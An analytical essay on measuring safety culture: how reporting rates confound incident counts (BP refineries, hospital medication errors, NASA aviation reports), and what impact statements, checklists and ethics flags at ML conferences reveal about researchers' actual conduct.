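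One defence of plant-specific indicators is that refineries differ, and a plant manager needs an indicator suited to the plant's own equipment more than one that allows comparison with other plants. That seems right for managers, but it leaves outsiders with little information for judging a plant's safety before an accident.

All three labour representatives on the drafting committee, including one from the United Steelworkers, withdrew in August 2009. The Chemical Safety Board had wanted the union to help write the standard. Workers at Texas City had been more worried about a catastrophe than executives had.

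### Medication errors in eight hospital units

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied eight units in two hospitals as part of a larger project on medication errors. She surveyed staff about their nurse manager, their working relationships and their unit's performance, and compared the answers with the rate of drug errors detected in each unit. She expected well-led units to have fewer errors, but units whose members rated their manager and unit more highly had higher rates. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the rates in the best and worst units differed more than tenfold.

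Edmondson suspected that the better units had higher recorded error rates because their staff were more willing to report mistakes, not because good leadership made nurses careless. To check, she had a second researcher interview staff and watch them work, without telling this researcher her results or hypothesis. An observer who knew which units had high error rates could easily have seen openness in exactly those units.

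The observer found large differences in how units treated mistakes. In the two units with the most reported errors, nurses said that documenting mistakes was normal and that they were not afraid to tell the manager. In other units, managers were more punitive. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes one nurse who, after making an error, "was made to feel like a two-year-old". These differences existed between units of the same hospital, so a single score for the whole hospital would have hidden them.

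Edmondson concluded that the detected error rate depends on both how many errors occur and how willing people are to report them. Where errors have serious consequences, willingness to report may matter more.

The study makes this explanation plausible but does not prove it. It covered only eight units, and the observer could describe how open people were but could not count undetected errors. Some units may also have had sicker patients who needed more drugs, which would give staff more chances to make mistakes. The higher error counts in the well-led units are therefore poor evidence that those units were more dangerous, but the results don't establish that they were safer. Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk* describes a later study in which nursing teams also reported more errors when their managers' commitment to safety matched what they said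 about it.

### Separating events from reports

The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the chance that someone reports each one. An observer who sees only the count cannot tell which of the two has changed. In this invented example, three hospital units each start with 100 errors a year, and staff report 20% of them.

| | Errors | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
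| All three units, first year | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Unit A, second year | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Unit B, second year | 150 | 20% | 30 |
| Unit C, second year | 200 | 5% | 10 |

In Unit A, errors halve while the share that staff report triples, so the number of reports rises by half. Unit B has the same increase in reports, but because it has become more dangerous. Unit C's figures look best, although it has the most errors. If AI companies disclose more incidents one year than the last, outsiders will be unable to tell from the count alone whether incidents have become more common or companies are reporting a larger share of them.

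One solution is to estimate the reporting rate separately. Suppose auditors check patient records in Unit A without seeing the staff's reports and find 20 errors. If staff had already reported 12 of those, the reporting rate is about 60%, and the unit's 30 reports imply about 50 errors (30 ÷ 0.6). This works only if auditors are no more likely to find the errors staff reported than the ones they didn't. If both groups mostly notice obvious errors, the estimated reporting rate will be too high and the estimated number of errors too low.

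Another approach is to compare near-miss reports with events that are hard to hide, such as deaths and fires. If reports rise while deaths and fires fall, better reporting is a good explanation for the rise. If both rise, as they did at Texas City from 2002 to 2004, at least some of the rise in reports probably reflects greater danger.

Asking staff whether they feel safe to report can also help, although BP's refineries show its limits. Cherry Point averaged 295 near-miss reports a year and Toledo 48. In the panel's 2006 survey, 7% of operators at Cherry Point disagreed that managers cared more about correcting hazards than about assigning blame, compared with 50% at Toledo. This fits Edmondson's explanation. But Carson averaged 36 reports a year, even though 16% of its operators disagreed. People may fail to report near misses because they are afraid, but also because they do not recognise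 them or because nobody asks.

### Bonuses and reporting

Paying people for low injury counts gives them a reason both to prevent injuries and to leave them unreported. Some evidence suggests the second effect occurred at Texas City, but none of it is conclusive. After a fire in March 2004, BP's own investigators wrote that the incentives at the refinery "may encourage hiding mistakes". BP's internal auditors warned the same year that relying on measures of outcomes could cause incidents to go unreported. The refinery's 2005 business plan said that staff were not reporting all incidents, but attributed this to fear of the consequences rather than to lost bonuses. BP's investigation of the explosion found no direct evidence that anyone had deliberately under-reported incidents, but it considered the bonus scheme a possible cause of lower reporting.

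In 2012, the US Government Accountability Office found few studies on whether rewards for low injury rates discourage reporting, although several experts thought they could.

Pay does seem to have affected other safety figures at Texas City. In 2002, the refinery completed 95% of its process safety tasks, such as fixing problems that audits had found. BP dropped this measure from the bonus formula in 2003, and by 2004 the figure had fallen to 79%. The process safety manager linked the decline to the change in the formula. This suggests bonuses can lead staff to do more safety work, as long as they mark a task as complete only when they have fixed the problem. The Telos consultants doubted that staff always did this, because they found a habit of ticking boxes and then forgetting the risk.

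BP changed its bonuses after the explosion. By 2006, all five US refineries were rewarding staff for completing process safety tasks from audits and for "Great Days", which most of the refineries defined as days without a safety, environmental or community incident. Because a safety incident still meant a recordable injury, a day on which someone was injured could count as a Great Day if the injury went unreported.

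### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation tries to remove the penalty for reporting instead. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all send them in.

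NASA's analysts read each report and may contact its author for details. They remove names and other identifying information before adding the report to a public database. The author receives a dated slip as proof of having reported. If the FAA later finds that the author broke a rule, it generally will not impose a fine or suspension if the violation was unintentional and the person reported it within 10 days, though it can still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or people with another violation in the previous five years.

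The system is useful for finding hazards, such as a confusing runway layout that several crews describe independently, but much less useful for measuring how common they are. NASA warns that the number of reports of a problem shows only the minimum number of times it occurred. The promise of leniency also affects which events people report, because a pilot who flew at the wrong altitude has more to gain from sending a report than one who noticed a badly placed sign.

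## Impact statements in machine learning papers

An impact statement is a passage in a research paper about the possible social consequences of the work. NeurIPS made one compulsory in 2020 and other conferences have adopted similar rules, so thousands are now publicly available. This makes them among the easiest signs of safety culture among researchers to collect. But they are also easy to write, and are usually written after the experiments are over, so a rise in their number could reflect a change in the research or only in how researchers describe it.

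### Before 2020

Before the requirement, influential papers almost never mentioned harm. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and rated it on a four-level scale: no mention of possible negative effects, a mention without discussion, a discussion, and a discussion that deepens the reader's understanding. Ninety-eight papers did not mention negative effects, one mentioned them without discussion, one discussed them, and none reached the top level. By comparison, 96 presented good performance as a merit.

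The coding was generous, since a discussion of harm reached the top level if it had as much detail as authors usually give to technical matters, even if the coders found it unconvincing. Pairs of coders independently rated 40% of the papers, and their agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But nearly every paper was at the same level, so that figure must depend on very few papers.

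Birhane and colleagues would have missed a harm that authors discussed only in an appendix, or a researcher who dropped a dataset for ethical reasons and never wrote about it. Their figure is a baseline for what authors wrote, but only weak evidence of how those authors acted.

### The 2020 requirement at NeurIPS

In early 2020, the NeurIPS organisers announced that every submission must include a statement on the work's broader impact, both positive and negative. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) report in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that reviewers had to check whether authors had addressed the topic adequately, but that the conference did not reject papers solely because of the statement.

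*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. The shortest were "Not applicable". The longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words.

NeurIPS had told authors with very theoretical or general work that they could opt out by writing that the section did not apply. Ashurst and colleagues treated every statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones. They counted 185 papers (10%) as opting out. They found 74 statements ambiguous, including one whose authors wrote that their method "brings risk" without elaborating. The opt-out rate is between 7% and 11%, depending on how one classifies these. Under the 60-word rule, a long paragraph with no content counts as an attempt.

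| Subject area | Papers | Opted out | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

Three-quarters of the theory papers included a statement of some kind, although their authors could probably have opted out. The large differences between subjects make averages hard to interpret. A laboratory that moved from theory into applications would probably write longer statements and opt out less often, even if its researchers had become no more careful. Opt-out rates differed less between purely academic papers (11%) and purely industrial ones (7%), and the industrial figure depends on only eight papers.

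Ashurst and colleagues also found that the average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", which they take as evidence that authors preferred to discuss benefits. Such counts can't distinguish an author who describes a negative effect from one who writes that there are none.

Reading the statements is slower but avoids that problem. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021) read a sample of 300. According to Ashurst and colleagues, Nanayakkara's team identified themes such as how specific and certain authors were about consequences, which areas of life they mentioned, and what they recommended for reducing harm. The study was qualitative, so it is a better guide to the kinds of statements authors wrote than to how common each kind was.

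Only 2 of the 100 highly cited earlier papers mentioned negative effects, whereas 90% of the 2020 papers had some kind of impact statement. The two figures measure different things in different samples, but the gap is far too large to be an accident of method. The organisers had told researchers to write a statement, so the increase doesn't show that researchers had become much more careful within a year or two.

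### Checklists and stock sentences

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section in 2021. The new organisers explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. They introduced a checklist with a question about whether authors had discussed any potential negative societal impacts, along with questions on other matters such as reproducibility.

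In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, David Liu and colleagues (2022) read 231 impact statements from the 2021 conference to see whether authors presented themselves as able to prevent harm and whom they made responsible for preventing it. This is useful to record because a statement that leaves all precautions to future users does not commit its authors to any action.

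ICML moved in the opposite direction. Its 2023 guidelines, based on the NeurIPS checklist, included a question about negative impacts. By 2024, its rules referred to an impact statement. In its 2026 call for papers, ICML requires a separate section on ethical aspects and future societal consequences, but supplies two sentences that authors may copy word for word. The first says that the paper aims to advance machine learning, and the second says that the work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

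ICML offers this text for work whose implications are "well established when advancing the field of machine learning", and authors decide whether their work qualifies. ICML encourages them to consider whether they have more to say, since the statement will be visible if a reviewer flags the paper for ethics review. On its *Research Ethics* page, ICML asks authors to discuss risks directly associated with their methods, data or application, but they need not deal comprehensively with speculative uses of a general-purpose method. This limit is reasonable, but it leaves a lot to the authors' judgement because many of the most powerful methods are general-purpose.

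Reviewers can be equally brief. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces the 2026 ICML review form, which allows reviewers to enter just "yes" if they think the authors have adequately addressed the societal impact of their work.

NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to complete the checklist but not to include a section on broader impacts. They can discuss negative impacts anywhere in the paper, including the supplementary material. Discussion in the main text counts towards the nine-page limit, whereas ICML does not count the impact statement towards its page limit. A paragraph on harm in the main text of a NeurIPS paper is therefore slightly better evidence that its authors thought it mattered than the same paragraph in an ICML impact statement.

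The stock text is a convenient indicator because a simple text search can find it. Each year, a conference could easily publish the share of papers that use it. However, a fall in that share would be hard to interpret because ICML allows authors to write with the help of language models. In 2026, authors can get a specific and plausible paragraph about their work's risks from a chatbot without thinking about those risks, whereas in 2020 writing one took at least a few minutes of thought.

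### What a "Yes" contains

The NeurIPS checklist has separate questions on the conference's code of ethics and on broader impacts. The first is whether the research conforms to the code "in every respect". An author can therefore vouch with a single "Yes" for everything the code covers, including fair pay for research participants, consent, withdrawn datasets, surveillance, security and licences.

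*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) answers "Yes" with the justification "Our research complies with the code of ethics." *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (Xu, Liu and Sutherland, 2026) gives an almost identical justification. Both answers are probably true, since the first paper analyses how existing language models work and the second proposes a statistical test, but someone could write either justification without reading the code of ethics.

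The answers on broader impacts vary more, and a "Yes" or "No" can be misleading. Blayney and colleagues answered "Yes" but called the impacts of their own work negligible and pointed readers to an appendix on the risks of the wider field. Xu and colleagues answered "No". They explained that their introduction briefly discussed a benefit (discouraging researchers from repeating tests until they get the result they want) but that they had not addressed any negative impacts. Their "No" describes the paper accurately, but it would lower a conference's score if "Yes" answers were counted.

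Other authors report that they saw no harm. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), which compares models that estimate the time until an event such as a patient's death, has "no obvious or inherent / direct links to potential harms", according to its checklist. Yet under the guidelines for that checklist question, authors should consider harm from incorrect results, an obvious concern if doctors use such models. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which tests whether AI can find errors in scientific papers, gives the justification "We don't see negative societal impact in this work." But a faulty error-finder could damage an innocent researcher's reputation. The authors may have considered these possibilities and dismissed them, but readers cannot tell from the checklist.

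### Optional and compulsory statements in music research

Ethics statements are optional at the conference of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR), which gives authors an extra page for them. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined the 133 papers from the 2024 conference and found that only 37 (28%) used the page. The average statement had 169 words, the same as at NeurIPS in 2020, and the median was 148.

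Six of the 37 statements reported only that an ethics board had approved the project. Two others reported that the authors saw no ethical issues or described where the data came from. The remaining 29 papers, or 22% of the total, discussed possible ethical implications. The most common concerns were copyright infringement (13 papers) and the loss of musicians' jobs (8). Only three mentioned the climate, although Barnett and colleagues think it was probably relevant to most of the work.

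At another music technology conference, New Interfaces for Musical Expression (NIME), ethics statements are compulsory. Of 50 papers from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned AI, 49 had one. Many statements were a single paragraph that followed the wording of the guidelines, which ask about funding, conflicts of interest and consent. Few went much deeper. The requirement apparently led authors to include statements, but mostly about what the guidelines listed. The comparison is imperfect because NIME attracts a different kind of research and its authors often discuss ethics elsewhere in the paper. Barnett and colleagues still favour compulsory statements, with a dedicated page and good examples.

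Barnett and colleagues also surveyed 25 prominent papers on music generation, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen had an ethics statement, and only two of those discussed copyright. They suspect that companies are wary of acknowledging the problem, though with so few statements, chance could explain much of the difference from ISMIR. The developers of one model, Moûsai, collected about 50,000 songs from Spotify, disclosed this, and used their ethics statement to defend it as legal. VampNet's developers trained their model on hundreds of thousands of scraped songs and included no ethics statement. A reader would learn more about how these teams treated musicians' work from their descriptions of the training data than from their ethics statements.

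### Promises that somebody checked

Readers can rarely check an impact statement against its authors' behaviour, because most statements don't commit them to anything. Medical journals offer a better test, because many of their papers include a statement that the authors will share their data on request, and anyone can ask.

Mirko Gabelica and colleagues (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, requested the data behind 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had stated that they were willing to share it. Authors replied for 254 papers (14%) and supplied the data for 122 (6.8%).

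Not everyone who failed to share their data had been insincere. Some may have changed jobs, overlooked the email or distrusted a request from strangers. Sharing data also takes work and brings authors little reward, whereas writing the statement takes almost no effort. The 6.8% figure can't be applied to machine learning, because medical data sharing is a different field and involves a different kind of promise. But it does show how far conduct can fall short of declarations when nobody enforces them.

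Some answers on the NeurIPS checklist allow the same kind of test. In *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Guo and Henao (2026) answered "No" to the question on open access and promised to release their code and datasets once a conference accepted the paper. A footnote on the first page says that the code and the trained model are already available, so the checklist answer may be out of date. Anyone can check whether the files are available. An auditor could collect every such promise from one year's papers and count how many the authors had kept a year later.

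### The case for impact statements

The best argument for impact statements is that they may slowly change researchers. Prunkl and colleagues list four potential benefits. Researchers know their own methods well, so they may anticipate uses and failures that others would miss. Early warning gives them and others time to act, for example by developing a safeguard or redirecting the research. Regular reflection could eventually lead a generation of researchers to consider consequences when choosing projects. Finally, a collection of statements would show where the field agrees and disagrees about risks.

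Prunkl and colleagues also warn that statements could be uninformative, give readers a false sense of security, or teach researchers to treat ethics as a formality to complete at the end. Writing the statement after the research is complete encourages this. Asking about risks earlier, in funding applications, is not enough by itself. In one trial that Prunkl and colleagues describe, nanoscience researchers applying for a British grant had to list the risks of their projects. Most listed minor ones such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. They later said that they had lacked guidance and felt unqualified for the task. Those who engaged more deeply had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

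Poor statements in the first year don't refute an argument about slow effects. Ashurst and colleagues caution that the 2020 authors had little guidance and few examples, and report that some investigated ethical issues thoroughly. NeurIPS dropped the requirement after one year, so it never tested whether several years of practice would have helped.

Evidence of new habits would have to come from situations where nobody asks for a statement. Researchers could compare the later work of authors who published at NeurIPS in 2020 with that of similar authors who published only at conferences that didn't require statements. If writing statements builds habits, the first group should do more tests for harm and restrict more risky releases, even in papers for venues with no rules on the subject. The effect of writing a single paragraph would probably be small, and a good comparison group would be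 hard to find because many researchers submit to several conferences.

Expertise is easier to test, because enough time has passed to check the predictions in the 2020 statements. Independent readers could list the harms that authors named and find out which have occurred. They could also list harms that have occurred and check whether the relevant papers' statements mentioned them. If authors with more practice were better at predicting harms, that would support Prunkl and colleagues. Longer or more polished statements would not be evidence of expertise, especially now that language models can write them.

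### A coding scheme for conduct

In 2020, NeurIPS accepted seven papers on condition that the authors revise their impact statement or remove problematic datasets. A count of papers that changed after ethics review would treat these two changes alike, although only removing a dataset alters the research. A better measure would record what the authors did, such as removing a dataset, and ignore the impact statement.

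| Action | What the paper must report | How to check it | What does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added test | A test for a specific harm, with its result | Inspect the code or repeat the test | A plan to test later |
| Restricted release | What the authors withheld or limited, why, and who can get access | Try to download it, then request access | Secrecy for commercial reasons |
| Removed dataset | Which data the authors dropped because of possible harm | Compare versions of the paper and the data | Data dropped because of poor quality |
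| Abandoned experiment | What the authors decided not to do, and at what stage | Earlier drafts or ethics board records | An idea left for future work |

The GPT-3 paper would qualify under the first row, because its long impact statement includes results from tests for gender, racial and religious bias. None of the checklist answers quoted above would qualify on its own. The scheme overlaps with the NeurIPS code of ethics, which recommends controlled access to models with a high risk of misuse.

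Two coders should rate each paper independently, using the methods, appendices and public files, with the impact statement removed so that it can't influence them. They should first decide, from a short description of the work, whether it carries a direct risk, and leave papers that don't out of the denominator. A theorem, for example, has no dataset to remove, and Blayney and colleagues released no new model that they could have restricted.

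Suppose a conference publishes 200 papers, coders judge 80 of them risky, and authors took at least one of the four actions for 12 of those 80. The rate is 15%. If the next year's conference has 120 risky papers and authors took an action for 18 of them, the count has risen by half but the rate is still 15%. The share of papers with an impact statement could be 100% in both years.

Reading papers this closely is slow, but automating the work introduces errors. Birhane and colleagues found that keyword searches and simple classifiers were biased towards whatever was easy to identify. Today's language models are much better at this task, but vague passages remain a problem. *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research* (2026), an automated study of language-processing papers, warns that its software makes mistakes, especially on vague statements, so it reports only broad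 patterns. Human coders should at least check a random sample of the software's output.

ICML now publishes the original submission and reviews of each accepted paper alongside the final version. This makes it easier for coders to compare drafts and see whether a test or a restriction appeared only after a reviewer asked for it.

Abandoned experiments will remain the hardest to count. If researchers cancel a whole project because it is too dangerous, there may be no paper to code, so the scheme will miss some of the most careful decisions. If conferences began to reward high scores, authors could also game the scheme by adding tests they were certain to pass, so coders should record how often an added test found a problem and what the authors did about it.

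## Ethics flags at ICLR and what authors changed afterwards

An ethics flag is a reviewer's formal mark that a submitted paper raises an ethical concern, unlike an impact statement, which authors write themselves. ICLR publishes the reviews of every submission, including those it rejects, so outsiders can check how authors responded to a flag. Four researchers at MIT and Harvard matched 446 flagged papers with later versions of the same work. In 83% of cases, the authors had done nothing about the concern or had changed only how they wrote about it.

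### How ethics review works

Any reviewer can flag a paper by ticking a box on the review form. At NeurIPS, area chairs, who each oversee a batch of papers, have also been able to flag papers. Ethics reviewers, many of them from outside machine learning, then read the paper and suggest changes.

Ethics reviewers only advise. At NeurIPS, the ordinary reviewers and chairs make the decisions, and they may reject a paper that grossly violates the code of ethics but rarely do (NeurIPS, 2026). A conference can also accept a paper on condition that its authors make particular changes.

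ICLR's chairs handle more of the ethics review themselves. The 2022 *Area Chair Guide* told area chairs to investigate each flag and make a non-binding recommendation, after which the paper might go to an ethics board. In 2023, five senior organisers sorted through 190 flagged papers. They handled policy matters, such as plagiarism, themselves and passed harder cases to an ethics committee, which discussed at least 20 papers in detail. The conference gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, so it could reject a weak paper without investigating its flag further.

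Few flags have serious consequences. Prunkl and colleagues report that NeurIPS forwarded only 13 papers to its ethics advisers in 2020, out of 9,467 submissions (*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). It rejected four of the 13 and accepted seven conditionally. So few papers reached the advisers partly because NeurIPS forwarded only those with strong technical reviews. The four rejections may also have had technical reasons, since NeurIPS did not reject papers on ethical grounds alone until 2021.

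In 2021, NeurIPS assigned ethics reviewers to flagged papers regardless of their quality. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The chairs accepted eight of these conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes in time. In 2023, ICLR accepted five papers conditionally.

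Data on outcomes for more recent years are patchy. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, listed 391 flagged papers in its *2024Q3 Reports* (2024). Of these, 75 needed a full ethics review, and the ethics committee recommended rejecting four. The NeurIPS (2025) fact sheet gives the number of ethics reviewers, 641, but not the number of flags. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports that ICML had 56 ethics reviewers for 24,661 submissions in 2026. If each reviewed five papers, the most that NeurIPS asks of its ethics reviewers, they could cover about 1% of the submissions.

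### How reliable flags are

At NeurIPS in 2021, 97% of ethics flags came from only one of a paper's reviewers. The conference also gave 882 papers to two independent committees that year. Reviewers on one committee flagged 23 papers and reviewers on the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so flags contain some information, but a paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other.

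Ethics reviewers disagreed too. Based on percentages from Bengio and colleagues, when two ethics reviewers read a flagged paper, neither saw an ethical issue in about 35% of cases, and only one did in another 26%. Some reviewers had flagged papers simply because the results were badly presented. Reviewers also missed papers they should have flagged, including some that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. The chairs found these late in the process by searching for keywords.

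The next year was similar. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that 103 of 419 flagged papers in the main programme had no apparent ethical issue. More than 112 flags came with no explanation, so the ethics reviewers had to guess the problem. In a separate group of papers that introduced datasets, 31 of the 81 flagged had a confirmed issue. The chairs considered 25 of these issues serious and another four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* require a written reason with every flag, which should make it easier for authors to respond and for researchers to judge whether they did.

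### Tracing 446 papers

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026, with 185,194 reviews. Reviewers raised ethics flags on 2,498 of the papers, all from 2022 or later because the 2021 data contained no public flags. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

The team then looked for later versions of those 1,857 papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work. Authors often change the title, abstract or list of co-authors before submitting to another conference, so the search combined variants of the title with surnames and terms from the abstract. It produced 601 plausible matches. The team read each pair of papers and confirmed that both were the same project in 446 cases.

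For each pair, the researchers located the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They classed a change as mainly rhetorical if the authors rewrote their claims, limitations or discussion of harms but left the technical work unchanged. Changes to procedures covered consent, oversight, access and release, while changes to methods covered data, models, evaluations and experimental design.

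| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change related to the concern | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34.3% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

The first two rows add up to 370 papers (83%), and the other three to 76 (17%). In those 76, authors had added safety evaluations, obtained consent or approval from an ethics board, removed identifying information, or changed who could access the data. The 95% confidence interval for the 17% is about 14% to 21%. It accounts for sampling error in the 446 papers, but not for misclassified papers or an unrepresentative sample of flagged papers.

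### Why authors might drop their concessions

Authors can reply to their reviews before the conference makes its decision, and reviewers can raise their scores in response. Nishi and colleagues propose that authors concede ethical points during this period because a higher score might get the paper accepted. After a rejection, those reviewers no longer have leverage, and the overlap between the two NeurIPS committees suggests that the next conference's reviewers usually won't raise the same concern.

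To test this, the team read the full review histories of 25 papers, chosen to cover different outcomes. They found long replies to ethical criticism, including partial concessions that did not appear in the later version, but they do not give a count. In most cases, only one reviewer had raised the ethical concern, while the others discussed technical problems. In at least one case, that reviewer gave the paper a 6 and the others gave it a 4 or 5, so an author who wanted a better score would have had more reason to satisfy the others.

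The team also invited 25 authors to interviews, and three accepted. The first described adding tables and metrics between submissions, and said reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". The second called peer review "really about an editorial process", but this author's team had recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation, as well as cutting the part reviewers objected to and rewriting the introduction. The third rewrote the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a "coin flip".

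None of the three described making a promise and then abandoning it. Their accounts fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that authors often don't think a reviewer's criticism is a good reason to change their research, whether or not the reviewer has leverage. In several of the 25 written replies, authors also treated the ethical concern as a dispute about the conventions of different disciplines.

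Conditional acceptances are better evidence that leverage matters. NeurIPS conditionally accepted eight papers in 2021 and eventually accepted all of them. But the sample is small, the papers were already close to publication, and some of the conditions may have been easy to meet.

*AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes an audit of papers accepted at ICLR 2025, in which authors made an average of 11.8 commitments per paper while replying to reviewers. They had not fulfilled about 25% of these in the final version, and missing experiments were among the most common omissions. This complicates the explanation, because reviewers also lose their leverage after a paper is accepted, yet authors still kept most of their promises. They may do so because anyone can compare an accepted paper with the public reviews beside it, whereas a rejected paper can reappear elsewhere under a new title.

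Researchers could tell these explanations apart by classifying the authors' replies for all 446 papers. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) has a suitable scheme that distinguishes conceding a point, promising a change by the final version and reporting a completed change. If authors who promised a change were hardly more likely to make it than authors who rejected the criticism, the promises were probably tactical. If they were much more likely, the main problem is that too few authors were persuaded.

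### What the 17% leaves out

Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. They found no later version for 1,411 of the 1,857 papers (76%).

Most of those papers probably disappeared for ordinary reasons. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracked 24,900 rejected ICLR submissions, flagged or not, and found that 71.2% never reappeared on arXiv or at another indexed venue. If flagged papers had reappeared at the same rate, about 535 would have done so, 89 more than Nishi and colleagues found. If authors abandoned all 89 because of the flag, and abandoning a project counts as a substantive change, the share of substantive changes would be 31% (165 of 535). This is a generous assumption, since the two studies searched in different ways and only one included withdrawn papers.

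Some flags did not warrant a response. At NeurIPS in 2021, about 35% of flags seemed unfounded to both ethics reviewers. If 35% of the ICLR flags were also unfounded, and none of the 76 substantive changes came from those papers, authors acted on about 26% of the well-founded flags.

Reviewers sometimes want only a rhetorical change. In many cases at NeurIPS in 2021, ethics reviewers just recommended that authors discuss an issue in the paper. An author who did so at ICLR would have complied fully and still counted towards the 83%. So would a team that already had its participants' consent and only needed to report it. Six of the 25 review histories involved practices that existed before the flag.

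The four researchers coded the papers themselves and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they do not report how often they agreed. If they wrongly placed one in ten of the 370 papers in the first two categories, the true share of substantive changes would be 25%.

Each of these corrections alone leaves the share below a third. There was no comparison group, so the effect of flags could be smaller than 17 percentage points. Authors revise rejected papers anyway and might have added an evaluation or removed some data without a flag. A better study would match each flagged paper with an unflagged one on a similar topic and with similar scores. If 10% of the unflagged papers gained the same kinds of safeguards, the flags would explain only about seven of the 17 percentage points.

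A second comparison would show whether authors treat ethical criticism differently from other criticism. Coders could measure what share of the technical objections to the same 446 papers led to new experiments or methods. If that share were also about 17%, the study would mainly show that authors ignore reviewers who reject them, and it would provide little evidence about how much weight authors give to safety.

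### Flag rates from 2022 to 2026

The number of flagged papers at ICLR rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Submissions also grew, from 3,391 (ICLR, 2022) to 19,525 (ICLR, 2026), so the share of papers with a flag rose less sharply, from 3.2% to 5.6%.

The number of flagged papers increased about tenfold, while the rate nearly doubled. At the 2022 rate, ICLR would have had about 616 flagged papers in 2026. Growth in submissions therefore accounts for roughly 509 of the 993 additional flagged papers, and the higher rate accounts for the other 484. Conferences count submissions slightly differently depending on how they treat invalid ones, but this has little effect on the rates. With the larger totals from Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics, the rates are 3.1% for 2022 and 5.6% for 2026.

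The table adds the other years with published figures. The ICLR 2023 total also comes from Paper Copilot, and the later NeurIPS figures come from NeurIPS (2023) and NeurIPS (2024).

| Conference | Submissions | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| ICLR 2022 | 3,391 | 107 | 3.2% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% |
| ICLR 2023 | 4,955 | 190 | 3.8% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% |
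| NeurIPS 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 1,100 | 5.6% |

Even the number of flagged papers is uncertain. Luccioni and colleagues reported 500 at NeurIPS in 2022, across the main programme and the datasets track, whereas the 2023 chairs gave 474.

The rate may have risen because papers got worse or because their subjects got riskier. A researcher who moves from classifying images to building AI agents may be just as careful as before and still give reviewers more to worry about. Reviewers may also have become stricter or better informed, which would be an improvement in safety culture. Since one reviewer is enough to flag a paper, assigning more reviewers to each paper would also raise the rate, even if nobody's standards changed.

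Language models probably also contributed. In 2026, ICLR treated undisclosed use of a language model as a violation of its code of ethics, which gave reviewers who suspected it a new reason to flag a paper. Some reviewers also had a model write the whole review, and a model may tick the ethics box more or less often than a person would.

Changes to the review form can have large effects. Reviewers in the main programme of NeurIPS 2022 could flag a paper without naming an area of concern, and 80 flagged papers had no area, while another 38 had "I don't know". NeurIPS removed both options in 2023. That year's chairs noted that the share of flagged papers with concerns about discrimination, bias and fairness had nearly tripled, from 13.0% to 33.7%. Some of that increase must come from reviewers who would previously have named no area. The chairs also seem to have divided the 122 papers from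 2023 by the 2022 total of 362. The correct total of 395 gives 30.9%.

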